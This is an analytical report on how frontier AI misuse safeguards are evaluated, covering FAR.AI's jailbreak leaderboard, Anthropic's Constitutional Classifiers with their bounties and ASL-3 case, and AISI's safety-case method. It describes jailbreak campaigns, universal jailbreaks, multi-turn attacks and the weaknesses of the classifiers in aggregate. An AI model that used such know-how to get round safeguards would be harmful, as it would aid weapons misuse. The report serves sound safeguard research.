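The launch post suggests that governments could write the standard into procurement rules or use it to decide which models to test more closely. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge such safeguards or compare them across models. The Minimal Standard offers one for a limited class of attacks. However, it bases the required level of protection on what the best companies already do, without estimating how much harm that level would allow.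 If the whole industry weakened its safeguards, the standard could become weaker too. A regulator would also have to define terms such as "reasonable" and "readily discoverable" numerically before enforcing it.

A fixed catalogue of attacks also gets easier to withstand as developers train against it, and FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report so they could fix the weaknesses. FAR.AI says it will revise the standard as attacks and defences change.

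### What a count of zero shows

No success in 1,000 random attacks means the true success rate among random combinations is probably below 0.3%, by the same arithmetic as for an answer rate. But 0.3% of 100 million combinations would still be 300,000 working jailbreaks. So the catalogue may well contain universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but random search would be a slow way to find them.

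A model with zero universal jailbreaks can still give harmful answers. An attack that worked on 70% of the requests in a domain would not have counted as universal, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave a harmful answer to one cyber request without any jailbreak.

More importantly, the 0.3% applies only to attacks drawn at random in the same way, and a skilled attacker adapts. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because they cost too much to run across so many prompts and models, although Timm and colleagues say such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended systems. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break an OpenAI or Anthropic model. Davies reported that AISI's team had succeeded against every frontier model it tried, and AISI has since got past GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards with the help of inside information. Five days after the leaderboard came out, Barton-Cooper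 and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that frontier developers' safeguards "are not robust".

Adaptive attacks may also change the order of the models. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco attacked 15 closed models with single prompts and with conversations that adapted to refusals. In conversation, the success rate rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16% against Claude models, and from about 18% to 73% against Gemini 3 Pro. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did fairly badly on single prompts but had the lowest rate in conversation, about 8%. Cisco used earlier models and different requests, so its percentages don't carry over to FAR.AI's test. Claude Fable 5 also ranked first for security and Grok 4.5 last in a separate index in F5's *Capability is closing the open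 closed gap security is not* (2026), which gives some outside support to the top and bottom of FAR.AI's ranking.

The results for Grok and Gemini are easier to interpret, because hundreds of working attacks are a problem regardless of how other attacks would perform. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. His objection is fair, since FAR.AI did not measure accuracy or uplift, but it doesn't explain why the same attacks failed on two competing models. SpaceXAI, the merged company that now makes Grok, did not respond to a reporter's request for comment.

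Both companies have since released newer models. FAR.AI had shared its findings with them before publication, which may partly explain why Grok 4.6 did so much better than Grok 4.5 on xAI's standard jailbreaks. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a newer independent comparison that covers Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes it as mainly a comparison of how models behave as agents. Gemini 4 did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material it processes, which is a different problem from refusing a user who asks for a weapon. But Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

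### Moving to the weakest provider

FAR.AI also concludes that everyone's security depends heavily on the least protected frontier model within an attacker's reach, because an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the outcome depends on whether the attacker finds a weak model before he gives up or attracts enough attention to be caught. Researchers at Cambridge found evidence that members of the terrorist group Boko Haram had used six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and Gleave says the group trains its members in jailbreaking. They could clearly switch services if one refused them, though the evidence does not show that they have done this.

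If the argument is right, another improvement to Claude Fable 5 would protect the public less than an ordinary set of filters on Grok. This assumes that either model would serve the attacker's purpose. Someone who needs help that only the most capable model can give gains nothing by switching to a weaker one, so the safeguards on the strongest model still matter a great deal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar allowance in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if existing models or tools already offer the same help.

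The argument also applies to open-weight models, which FAR.AI left out of the leaderboard's first edition while it works out a fair standard for them. They are easier to break than Grok, and Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one. If all American developers adopted the best safeguards, he expects the remaining misuse to move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. Better safeguards on Grok and Gemini would then protect people only against what those models can do and open ones cannot. If open models stay about seven months behind, as they were on the simulated network attack, the protection would last roughly that long for each new capability, while some hospitals take more than a year to install a software patch.

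## Anthropic's classifiers: from bug bounty to the decision to deploy

Anthropic has paid people to attack its classifiers and to change their approach whenever the system blocked them, whereas FAR.AI ran one fixed list of attacks against every model. In May 2025, Anthropic used the results from its classifiers to justify releasing Claude Opus 4. It had not ruled out that the model could help a novice obtain a CBRN weapon.

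### How the classifiers are built

Anthropic builds its Constitutional Classifiers from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the system may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, the permitted categories include high-school chemistry and common medicines, while the forbidden ones include acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The permitted list limits over-refusal, because a classifier needs examples of harmless questions that resemble the forbidden ones.

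A helpful-only model then writes questions in every category, with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic creates more examples by translating these, rewording them and putting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also prompts a model to invent further attacks, and adds harmless questions from contractors. If a new threat appears, the company can change a rule and generate new training data without collecting real examples by hand.

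Two classifiers are trained on this material, an input classifier for requests and an output classifier for answers. The output classifier has to work while the main model is writing, because users see the text as it is generated. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the system stops the answer there.

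This makes training awkward, because each example has one label for the whole answer but the classifier has to judge from a fragment. In use, what matters is the highest estimate so far, since the system can't take back a decision to stop. Training on the highest estimate alone is unstable, though, because the classifier then learns from only one token per example. Anthropic therefore uses a mixture:

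estimate used in training = (1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. Stopping at the first high estimate means that one classifier error is enough to cut off a harmless answer, and a long answer has more chances for error.

### The first bounty

Anthropic ran its first large test through HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report security flaws. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academics, experienced red-teamers and motivated newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. They tried for two months to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by the prototype classifiers, to answer ten forbidden CBRN questions with a single jailbreak. The reward rose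 with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in all.

The effort is usually summarized as "over 3,000 hours", which is the low end of Anthropic's estimate. Anthropic counted the blocks of time in which each participant used the system and calibrated the total against participants' own reports. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The true figure could be lower still, because participants may have overstated how long they worked.

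To grade the answers, Anthropic had helpful-only models answer each question. A language model turned the details that recurred in those answers into a rubric, a list of points that a useful answer should contain. A grading model then counted how many of these points a jailbroken answer included. The answer passed if it scored at least half the average of the helpful-only answers. For most of the program, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. A novice trying to build a real weapon would get no such feedback and could not easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

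None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions when half the full score was enough to count as an answer, and nine answered more than six. When Anthropic instead required as much detail as a helpful-only model gives, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining all his reports. This stricter result is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants were paid for reaching half the score and had no reason to go further.

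The questions also varied a lot in difficulty. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, while over 30 succeeded on the easiest. An attacker who needed answers to the easier questions would have faced a much weaker defence than the overall result suggests.

Many of the highest-scoring reports owed their scores more to weaknesses in the grading than to weaknesses in the classifiers. Long answers, for instance, earned points through their length. Anthropic thinks many of these answers were much less useful than their scores implied, so the classifiers may have done better than the count of passes suggests. But a rubric can also underrate a useful answer that doesn't use the expected details, and Anthropic acknowledges errors in both directions.

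One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic did not count this against the classifiers, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers. A test of the whole product should count it as a break, though, because an attacker can exploit a software fault as well as a weak classifier.

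Anthropic also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts with different safeguards switched on, using the half-score bar:

| System | Prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training gave almost no protection against these attackers, and most of the protection came from the input classifier. The result in the first row is surprisingly low for a model with no safeguards. Anthropic says this is probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the filters, so even a model that complied often answered a different question.

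To connect the result with real harm, Anthropic modeled a weapons project as a series of steps that each require a good answer. It assumed that the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on the best participant's six out of ten. The chance of completing a ten-step project that needs a detailed answer at every step is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't fill a gap from a textbook or by trying again. An attacker who can do either has much better odds. Anthropic offers the calculation only as an illustration.

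### A practical version, and a public attack on it

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The company then widened the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers, this time for chemical weapons only. The resulting system cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

That automated test had a lower threshold for a successful attack than the bounty, since an answer counted if it covered a quarter of the topics in the helpful-only answers and at least two harmful ones. Anthropic had also removed prompts that failed even on a helpful-only model, which explains why the rate without classifiers was much higher than the 14% in the replay. No single way of transforming the questions got answers to all ten.

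In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that this rise was not statistically significant, which is partly due to the small sample. The rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers against chemical weapons. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions in order. Nearly 14,000 people tried, and 339 got past at least one question. Anthropic based its main figures on those 339, who held more than 300,000 chats over an estimated 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. Anthropic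 judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

| | First bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 405 invited, 183 active | open to all; 339 passed a question |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Questions | ten, on CBRN weapons | eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | usually one resubmission | repeated automatic grading |
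| Answered every question | nobody | four, one with a universal jailbreak |

The two tests had different results partly because they tested different systems. A filter that refuses almost half of all requests is hard to get past, and the one in the public challenge was presumably far less strict. The grader also made the challenge easier, because participants could adjust an attack, submit it and learn within moments whether it had worked. Those who got past the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of this.

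Chance may also have contributed to the difference. If attackers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, as in the public challenge, the probability of finding none in 4,720 hours is about 28%, so the two results are compatible with equally strong systems. If all four complete passes count as universal, the probability drops below 1% and the difference looks real. The conclusion therefore depends on how strictly "universal" is defined, and the two tests did not use quite the same definition.

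### The case for releasing Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections for models that reach certain levels of capability. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or use CBRN weapons. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it had not established that the model was this capable but could not rule it out. In a trial where people planned how to acquire a bioweapon, those using Opus 4 without safeguards scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, just under the company's threshold of 2.8.

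The standard requires Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model and sets seven criteria. The company must map the ways someone could catastrophically misuse the system, build several layers of defence, and show by red-teaming that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. It must find and fix jailbreaks promptly, and specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk is still acceptable. It also needs equivalent controls for trusted users who get weaker safeguards, and for copies of the model that run on a partner's systems.

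Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company met these criteria. The argument resembles a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has no numerical target because Anthropic believes nobody can yet reliably quantify the risk of an AI-assisted attack. Anthropic instead interprets the standard as a duty to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. Anthropic keeps some evidence internal, including the detailed threat models and the documents on partners' systems, so outsiders can't check two of the seven criteria.

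Anthropic considers the most likely threat to be a novice who finds a jailbreak on the internet and uses it for weeks or months to get answers to dozens of questions. When the company wrote the policy, such jailbreaks were easy to find for almost any model. The report cites the public challenge as evidence that they had become much harder to produce. The four people who finished each worked for at least 33 hours, and for 50 on average. After getting seven correct answers, each needed at least three more hours to get the eighth, so their methods did not simply carry over from one question to the next.

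Anthropic also ran two automated tests of the new classifiers before the release. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions. They also stopped 98.3% of the attacks that had earned at least half marks in earlier bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for the prototype. Both tests used fixed attacks, and the 10,000 prompts amount to far fewer independent observations because they are variations on only 25 questions.

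Because Anthropic expected people to find new jailbreaks, much of its case depends on rapid response. When someone reports a jailbreak, a language model generates many variations on it, and Anthropic trains a new classifier on them. The company tested this on about 16,000 prompts from the first bounty, split by date. Training on variations of the earlier half reduced the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although getting it into the product could take days. The retraining also increased false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, so each patch may make the system less useful to legitimate researchers.

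Based on this, Anthropic estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. It considered the other routes unlikely, including private jailbreaks, stolen trusted-user accounts and theft of the model. It also acknowledged that its protection was weaker against someone who needed only a little help.

### An uplift trial with a working jailbreak

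The report's most unusual evidence comes from a trial that tested whether a jailbreak would help people with no experience in biology plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Anthropic recruited 24 such people, all with scientific or technical backgrounds. One group of eight had only the internet, another also had a model without safeguards, and the third had a safeguarded model and a tool that ran a jailbreak developed by an expert. Biosecurity specialists graded their plans.

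The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only the internet. So this jailbreak got answers out of the model, but they do not seem to have been very useful.

However, with eight people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about one and a half standard deviations or more, so it could have missed moderate help from the jailbreak. The group that used the jailbreak also had technical trouble at first and got an extra day to compensate. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and warns against applying them to other jailbreaks.

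Later results support that warning. Anthropic tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. If two known attacks differ this much, a third could well lower the score less, and Gleave has cited newer work from Anthropic in which jailbreaks caused almost no loss of performance in recent models. The degradation helps defenders, but they can't rely on it as a safeguard.

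The scores from the public challenge don't settle the matter either. Anthropic reports that helpful-only answers scored consistently much higher than jailbroken ones. On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored between 59% and 75% of the helpful-only average, but on the second question they scored higher, with 4.8 points against 4.4. Participants also moved on as soon as they reached the passing score, so most of their averages are just above it, as Anthropic acknowledges. Their jailbreaks may have been capable of much higher scores.

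### Does the argument hold?

The evidence from human testers came from systems other than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic says the deployed classifiers were smaller and had a lower target for false alarms, both of which could make them weaker. The public challenge was also about chemical weapons, whereas the uses that Anthropic most wanted to block in Claude Opus 4 were biological. Before the release, Anthropic (2025) ran a new invitation-only bounty, offering up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of the updated classifiers on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It closed the program on 18 May and moved the participants to Claude Opus 4 four days later. Bounty participants and other red-teamers found several jailbreak methods that worked. Anthropic says it had effective fixes for them, but the public version of the report gives no hours or success rates for this round.

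The estimate of one day in five to ten is a judgment, and Anthropic does not show how it arrived at the figure. The share of days on which a public jailbreak works is roughly the number that appear per day multiplied by the days each one lasts. If a new one appeared every month, Anthropic would have to find and fix each within three to six days for the estimate to hold. That seems feasible given its retraining times, provided that it hears about the jailbreak quickly and that retraining works. The test of retraining is encouraging but was fairly easy, because both halves of the data came from the same bounty, with the same ten questions and many of the same people.

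Even if the estimate is right, a working jailbreak is available on 36 to 73 days a year. This is tolerable if an attacker needs help throughout a long project and gets stuck without it, but much less reassuring if they can save their questions for a day when a jailbreak works. Anthropic admits that it can't be confident an attacker would need continuing help, since someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone.

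Private jailbreaks are a harder problem for the argument. Anthropic considers them unlikely to provide lasting help because the attacker would have to find one well before the bounty hunters and everyone else looking. This assumes that different people tend to find the same weaknesses. If a system has many weaknesses, the bounty hunters can report dozens without finding the one the attacker uses. Anthropic's best reply is that fixing one jailbreak often protects against other kinds of attack, which some experimental evidence supports. The bounty also gives people who find a jailbreak a reason to report it, since the top reward of $26,000 pays $520 an hour for fifty hours of work.

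The evidence suggests that by May 2025 a novice could no longer expect to break this system with a method found in a quick search. That is close to what Anthropic set out to show, and it was a real improvement on refusal training alone. The evidence does not show that a skilled and patient attacker would fail. Anthropic expected that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

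Later disclosures revealed weaknesses in parts of the plan that the red-teaming did not cover. The 2025 report listed offline monitoring, in which slower, more powerful classifiers review past conversations, as one layer of defence. By February 2026 Anthropic had lowered its priority because it had not been useful enough in practice. The company had also exempted some customers from the classifiers, including users on the US government's classified networks and a life-sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions. Anthropic still judged the catastrophic risk from chemical and biological misuse of its models to be "very low but not negligible".

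A larger gap came to light in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers had not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Contractors are a narrower group than the public, and unfiltered access is not evidence of misuse. But in 2025 Anthropic had written that it would regard any period with its output classifiers down as somewhat worse than a period with a public jailbreak, and that it expected such periods to be rare. Attacks on the public product could not have revealed this gap, because the classifiers were working there; finding it required an inventory of every route to the model.

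### The nuclear classifier

Much of the knowledge about nuclear weapons is secret, so a private company can't decide alone which questions are dangerous. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. They announced a nuclear classifier on 21 August 2025, after more than a year of working together, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). NNSA staff had red-teamed Claude in a secure environment, and the agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs it could share. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that distinguishes conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

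Anthropic and the NNSA tested their classifier on more than 300 synthetic prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. They used synthetic prompts to protect the privacy of Anthropic's users and the NNSA's secrets. The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct.

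Together, these three figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. That leaves only about 80 benign prompts out of 300, so even with no false alarms among them, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. Harmful conversations are so rare in real traffic that a 3.6% rate would produce far more false alarms than real detections. The classifier did raise some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of its real traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, identified them as harmless.

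The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know that it was running. This helps check whether it recognises dangerous questions outside the synthetic set. It is little evidence of how well the classifier would resist someone trying to get past it, and Anthropic has published no results on that. The nuclear figures are therefore closer to an answer rate on plain requests than to the bounty results.

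### The 2026 successor

Anthropic kept its bounty open after the release of Claude Opus 4, with an average of more than 100 active participants a month, and used it to compare new designs. A version of the original design, with separate input and output classifiers, did not perform well. Participants found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight target questions at the half-score bar, and reported that this took an average of 27 hours. That is about half the mean time in the public challenge, which suggests that attackers had learned how to deal with classifiers, as Anthropic predicted in 2025.

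The main weakness was that the output classifier judged an answer without seeing the question. Anthropic replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the two together. This was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so the company put a cheap classifier in front to decide which conversations needed a closer look. The final design, Constitutional Classifiers++, uses a probe for this first check. A probe is a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, which the model has to compute anyway. It sends about 5.5% of traffic on to a full exchange classifier, and the system then combines the scores of the two:

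final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than two ordinary classifiers because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two classifiers that read the text.

Anthropic measured robustness mainly by the rate at which participants discovered "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that answered more than five of the eight questions at the half-score bar:

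| System | Queries by red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

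The cost column compares the classifiers with one another. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the classifiers of early 2025. This saving matters for safety as well as profit, because a company is more likely to protect every product if protection is cheap.

The gain in robustness is less certain than the table suggests. If the final system had been no better than the separate classifiers, participants would have been expected to make 3.7 discoveries in 198,000 queries, but would still have had about a 12% chance of making one or none. The data can't distinguish the final system from the two in the middle rows at all. Anthropic also changed the questions, the rewards and the guidance to participants between campaigns, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

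A rate per query accounts for how much testing each system received, but near-identical prompts can dilute it, just as old jailbreaks dilute an answer rate. Discovery time is closer to what an attacker would care about. The single vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, which Anthropic points out is the longest time to a first discovery for any of the four systems. But vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took 33 hours on average, and the one universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100. With so few discoveries, the ranking depends on which of these times one compares.

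In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found a jailbreak that made the final system answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, treats this as the first time Anthropic's approach reached zero universal jailbreaks. The prototype had also reached zero, but it refused 44% of traffic. The final system refuses only 0.05%, which makes its result more impressive. However, the two-stage system showed that a bounty can miss universal jailbreaks. No participant in the bounty found a jailbreak that answered every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would, but experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

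In February 2026 AISI reported an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours people need to find one by hand are no longer the minimum effort needed to break such a system. Those hours are still useful for estimating what an attacker without special tools would face. For attackers with such tools, developers need to know how much computing time and how many requests the search takes, and whether they would notice and ban the accounts before it succeeded. Anthropic's bounties could not measure whether bans would come in time, because participants could keep attacking however often the classifiers caught them.

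## The UK AI Security Institute's method: from attack cost to a deployment decision

A developer who learns that a jailbreak takes thirty hours to find still has to decide whether that is long enough. AISI separates the question of what to measure about a safeguard from that of what result should permit a release. It has published two documents on these questions, a set of principles in February 2025 and an example safety case in May.

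*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* contains five principles that double as a step-by-step plan, and comes with a template for developers to fill in. AISI describes the steps like this:

1. State the safeguard requirements. The developer turns a rule for users ("users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model") into a requirement for the safeguards ("safeguards must prevent users from doing so"). It also names the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions.
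2. Establish a safeguards plan. The developer lists the access, system and maintenance safeguards it intends to use. Protection against theft of the model falls outside the plan.
3. Document evidence of sufficiency. This can come from red-teaming, fixed test sets or automated attacks. Third parties should gather some of the evidence or check what the developer has gathered.
4. Establish a plan for regular assessment, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
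5. Decide whether the evidence and the assessment plan are sufficient. The developer writes down its justification, shows it to outsiders for criticism and may publish a redacted version.

These five steps contain no numbers. A developer could follow them all with a requirement so weak that almost any safeguard would meet it, and the last step calls for a decision without specifying how much evidence is enough. The safety case is an attempt to fill that gap.

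### A fictional developer and its red team

AISI wrote *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* with researchers from Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. The paper describes an imaginary developer whose assistant, without safeguards, could help people cause large-scale harm. Because the developer can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous, it has to show that the safeguards keep the expected harm, measured in deaths per year or in money, below a fixed threshold.

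The attacker is a novice who works alone, with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000. An effort counts as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The argument does not cover professionals, organised groups or states.

The developer uses most of the usual safeguard layers, some in a strict form. Users must prove their identity, which makes it hard to open a new account after a ban, and the developer reports the worst cases to the police. It offers a bounty for jailbreaks and buys them on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might spend. Every 24 hours it retrains the model and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has found or received.

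Specialists then write a list of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route to harm. They keep the list secret from the staff who build the safeguards, because those staff might otherwise train the system to pass the test. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the specialists can substitute safer ones, provided the safeguards treat both kinds alike.

The red team consists of hired experts and bounty hunters. The experts get a wage and a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, and the developer drops those who do much worse than their colleagues. None of them may own shares in the company, since a shareholder gains if the product is released. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as the unguarded model's. The red-teamers learn their scores and can try again.

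The result is a curve for each red-teamer that relates the hours spent on evading the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. The shape of the curve matters as much as its starting point. In an invented example, a red-teamer gets nothing from one system for 40 hours, then finds a universal jailbreak and gets six answers an hour. On a second system, every answer takes her three hours. After 14 answers, both systems have taken her about 42 hours. But a hundred answers take about 57 hours on the first system and 300 on the second, so the second is much safer against anyone with a long project. If the systems were compared only by time to first jailbreak, the first would look safer.

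The developer tests bans separately because repeatedly banning red-teamers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results erratic. In the main test, the developer only tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds hours to their total. A second red team measures how many hours to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts estimate the effect of methods that are illegal to try. This part of the design is useful because, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, current evaluations mostly focus on the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after release.

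The timing of patches also needs adjusting, because a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests in an afternoon. A novice working on a practical project can use only a few answers a day, and the developer may have patched the jailbreak by the next morning. In the test, the developer therefore patches after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If red-teamers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can give several variations of one jailbreak to different people to collect more data on how well the patches work.

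### From hours to risk

The uplift model estimates risk in three situations: with no AI assistant, with an unguarded one and with a guarded one. In each case,

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage per success. The function *p*(*t*) gives the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people persist before they stop. The uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with none. (The printed formula for the second of these uses the success curve of the unguarded assistant, which looks like a misprint.)

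The risk model represents safeguards only as a delay. Suppose an unguarded assistant would answer 60 requests in 30 days and bring a novice to a 10% chance of success. If he needs 20 extra days of jailbreaking to get the same answers from the guarded assistant, he reaches 10% on day 50. Safeguards reduce risk mainly because some people give up between day 30 and day 50. They have little effect beyond the 20-day delay on someone who would have kept trying for a year.

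The model can produce a negative uplift because it assumes that the novice makes the same requests in the same order, however long each one takes. If the safeguards are strong enough, his estimated chance of success falls below what it would be without the assistant. A real person would give up on the assistant and use another source, such as a textbook. A developer should therefore treat the chance of success without the assistant as the minimum for the estimate with the guarded assistant. Otherwise, a good safeguard against one group of people would appear to cancel out harm from another.

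### An invented example, and a published jailbreak

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse an assistant. If they can't get past its safeguards, 600 give up within 10 hours and 950 within 100 hours. When a bypass takes 10 hours, 400 people get through. If the developer strengthens the safeguards so that a bypass takes 100 hours, only 50 do.

Now suppose that one of the 50 posts the method online, where anyone can find it and use it within an hour, and that only 100 of the 1,000 people would give up sooner than that. While the method works, people get through at a rate of 900 a year, more than twice the rate before the developer improved anything. If people start at an even rate through the year, the total is 50 + 850 × (days the jailbreak works ÷ 365):

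| Days per year with a working public jailbreak | People who get through |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 52 |
| 10 | 73 |
| 30 | 120 |
| 90 | 260 |
| 150 | 399 |
| 365 | 900 |

About 150 days of public exposure would cancel the benefit of making the bypass ten times harder. Anthropic estimates that a public jailbreak of its own classifiers exists on 10% to 20% of days, which would put the total here at between 135 and 220 people. So once jailbreaks are hard to find, the speed of the response affects the total more than making them even harder to find. Making a bypass impossible, rather than 100 hours' work, would prevent misuse by at most 50 people, while cutting public exposure from 90 days to 10 would prevent misuse by 187.

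The table counts everyone who gets through, even briefly, so it overstates the harm from short exposures if attackers need months of help. But it leaves out people who give up in March and return in June because they read about a jailbreak, and hobbyists who publish jailbreaks with no intention of misuse.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* uses a simulation to account for how long misuse attempts take. Novices start their attempts at random times, and at a chosen time a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards ineffective. Novices already partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster pace possible without safeguards. With the example's parameters, the annual risk exceeds the threshold three months after the jailbreak, because even a novice with full access needs a long time to finish.

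The developer therefore adopts three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It continues red-teaming while the product is on sale, and lets the testers search the internet and buy jailbreaks as an attacker could. If the estimate is heading above the threshold, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within one month. That is well under three months, but AISI and its co-authors chose the one-month limit arbitrarily, and the three months depend on their example parameters. A month would be far too slow if a jailbreak let somebody cause the harm within days.

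The number of people who get through is also a poor measure of risk, because patient people are more likely to go on to cause harm. Suppose that each of the 50 most patient people has a 5% chance of causing the harm, and each of the other 350 has a 0.1% chance. If a bypass takes 10 hours, all 400 get through, and the expected number of successes is 2.85 a year. If it takes 100 hours, only the 50 get through, and the expected number is 2.5. The number of people falls by 88%, but the expected harm falls by only 12%. The uplift model allows for this, since *p*(*t*) rises with time, but the estimate then depends heavily on a few very persistent people about whom nobody has much data.

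### Do the premises hold?

Roughly, the argument is that the risk stays acceptable if all of the following claims are true. The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along the chosen route. The red team finds that route at least as easy as novices would. The uplift model converts the red team's hours into an estimate that is no lower than the true risk, now and for the coming month. That estimate is below the threshold, the developer will act within a month if it rises, and the safeguards will stay on.

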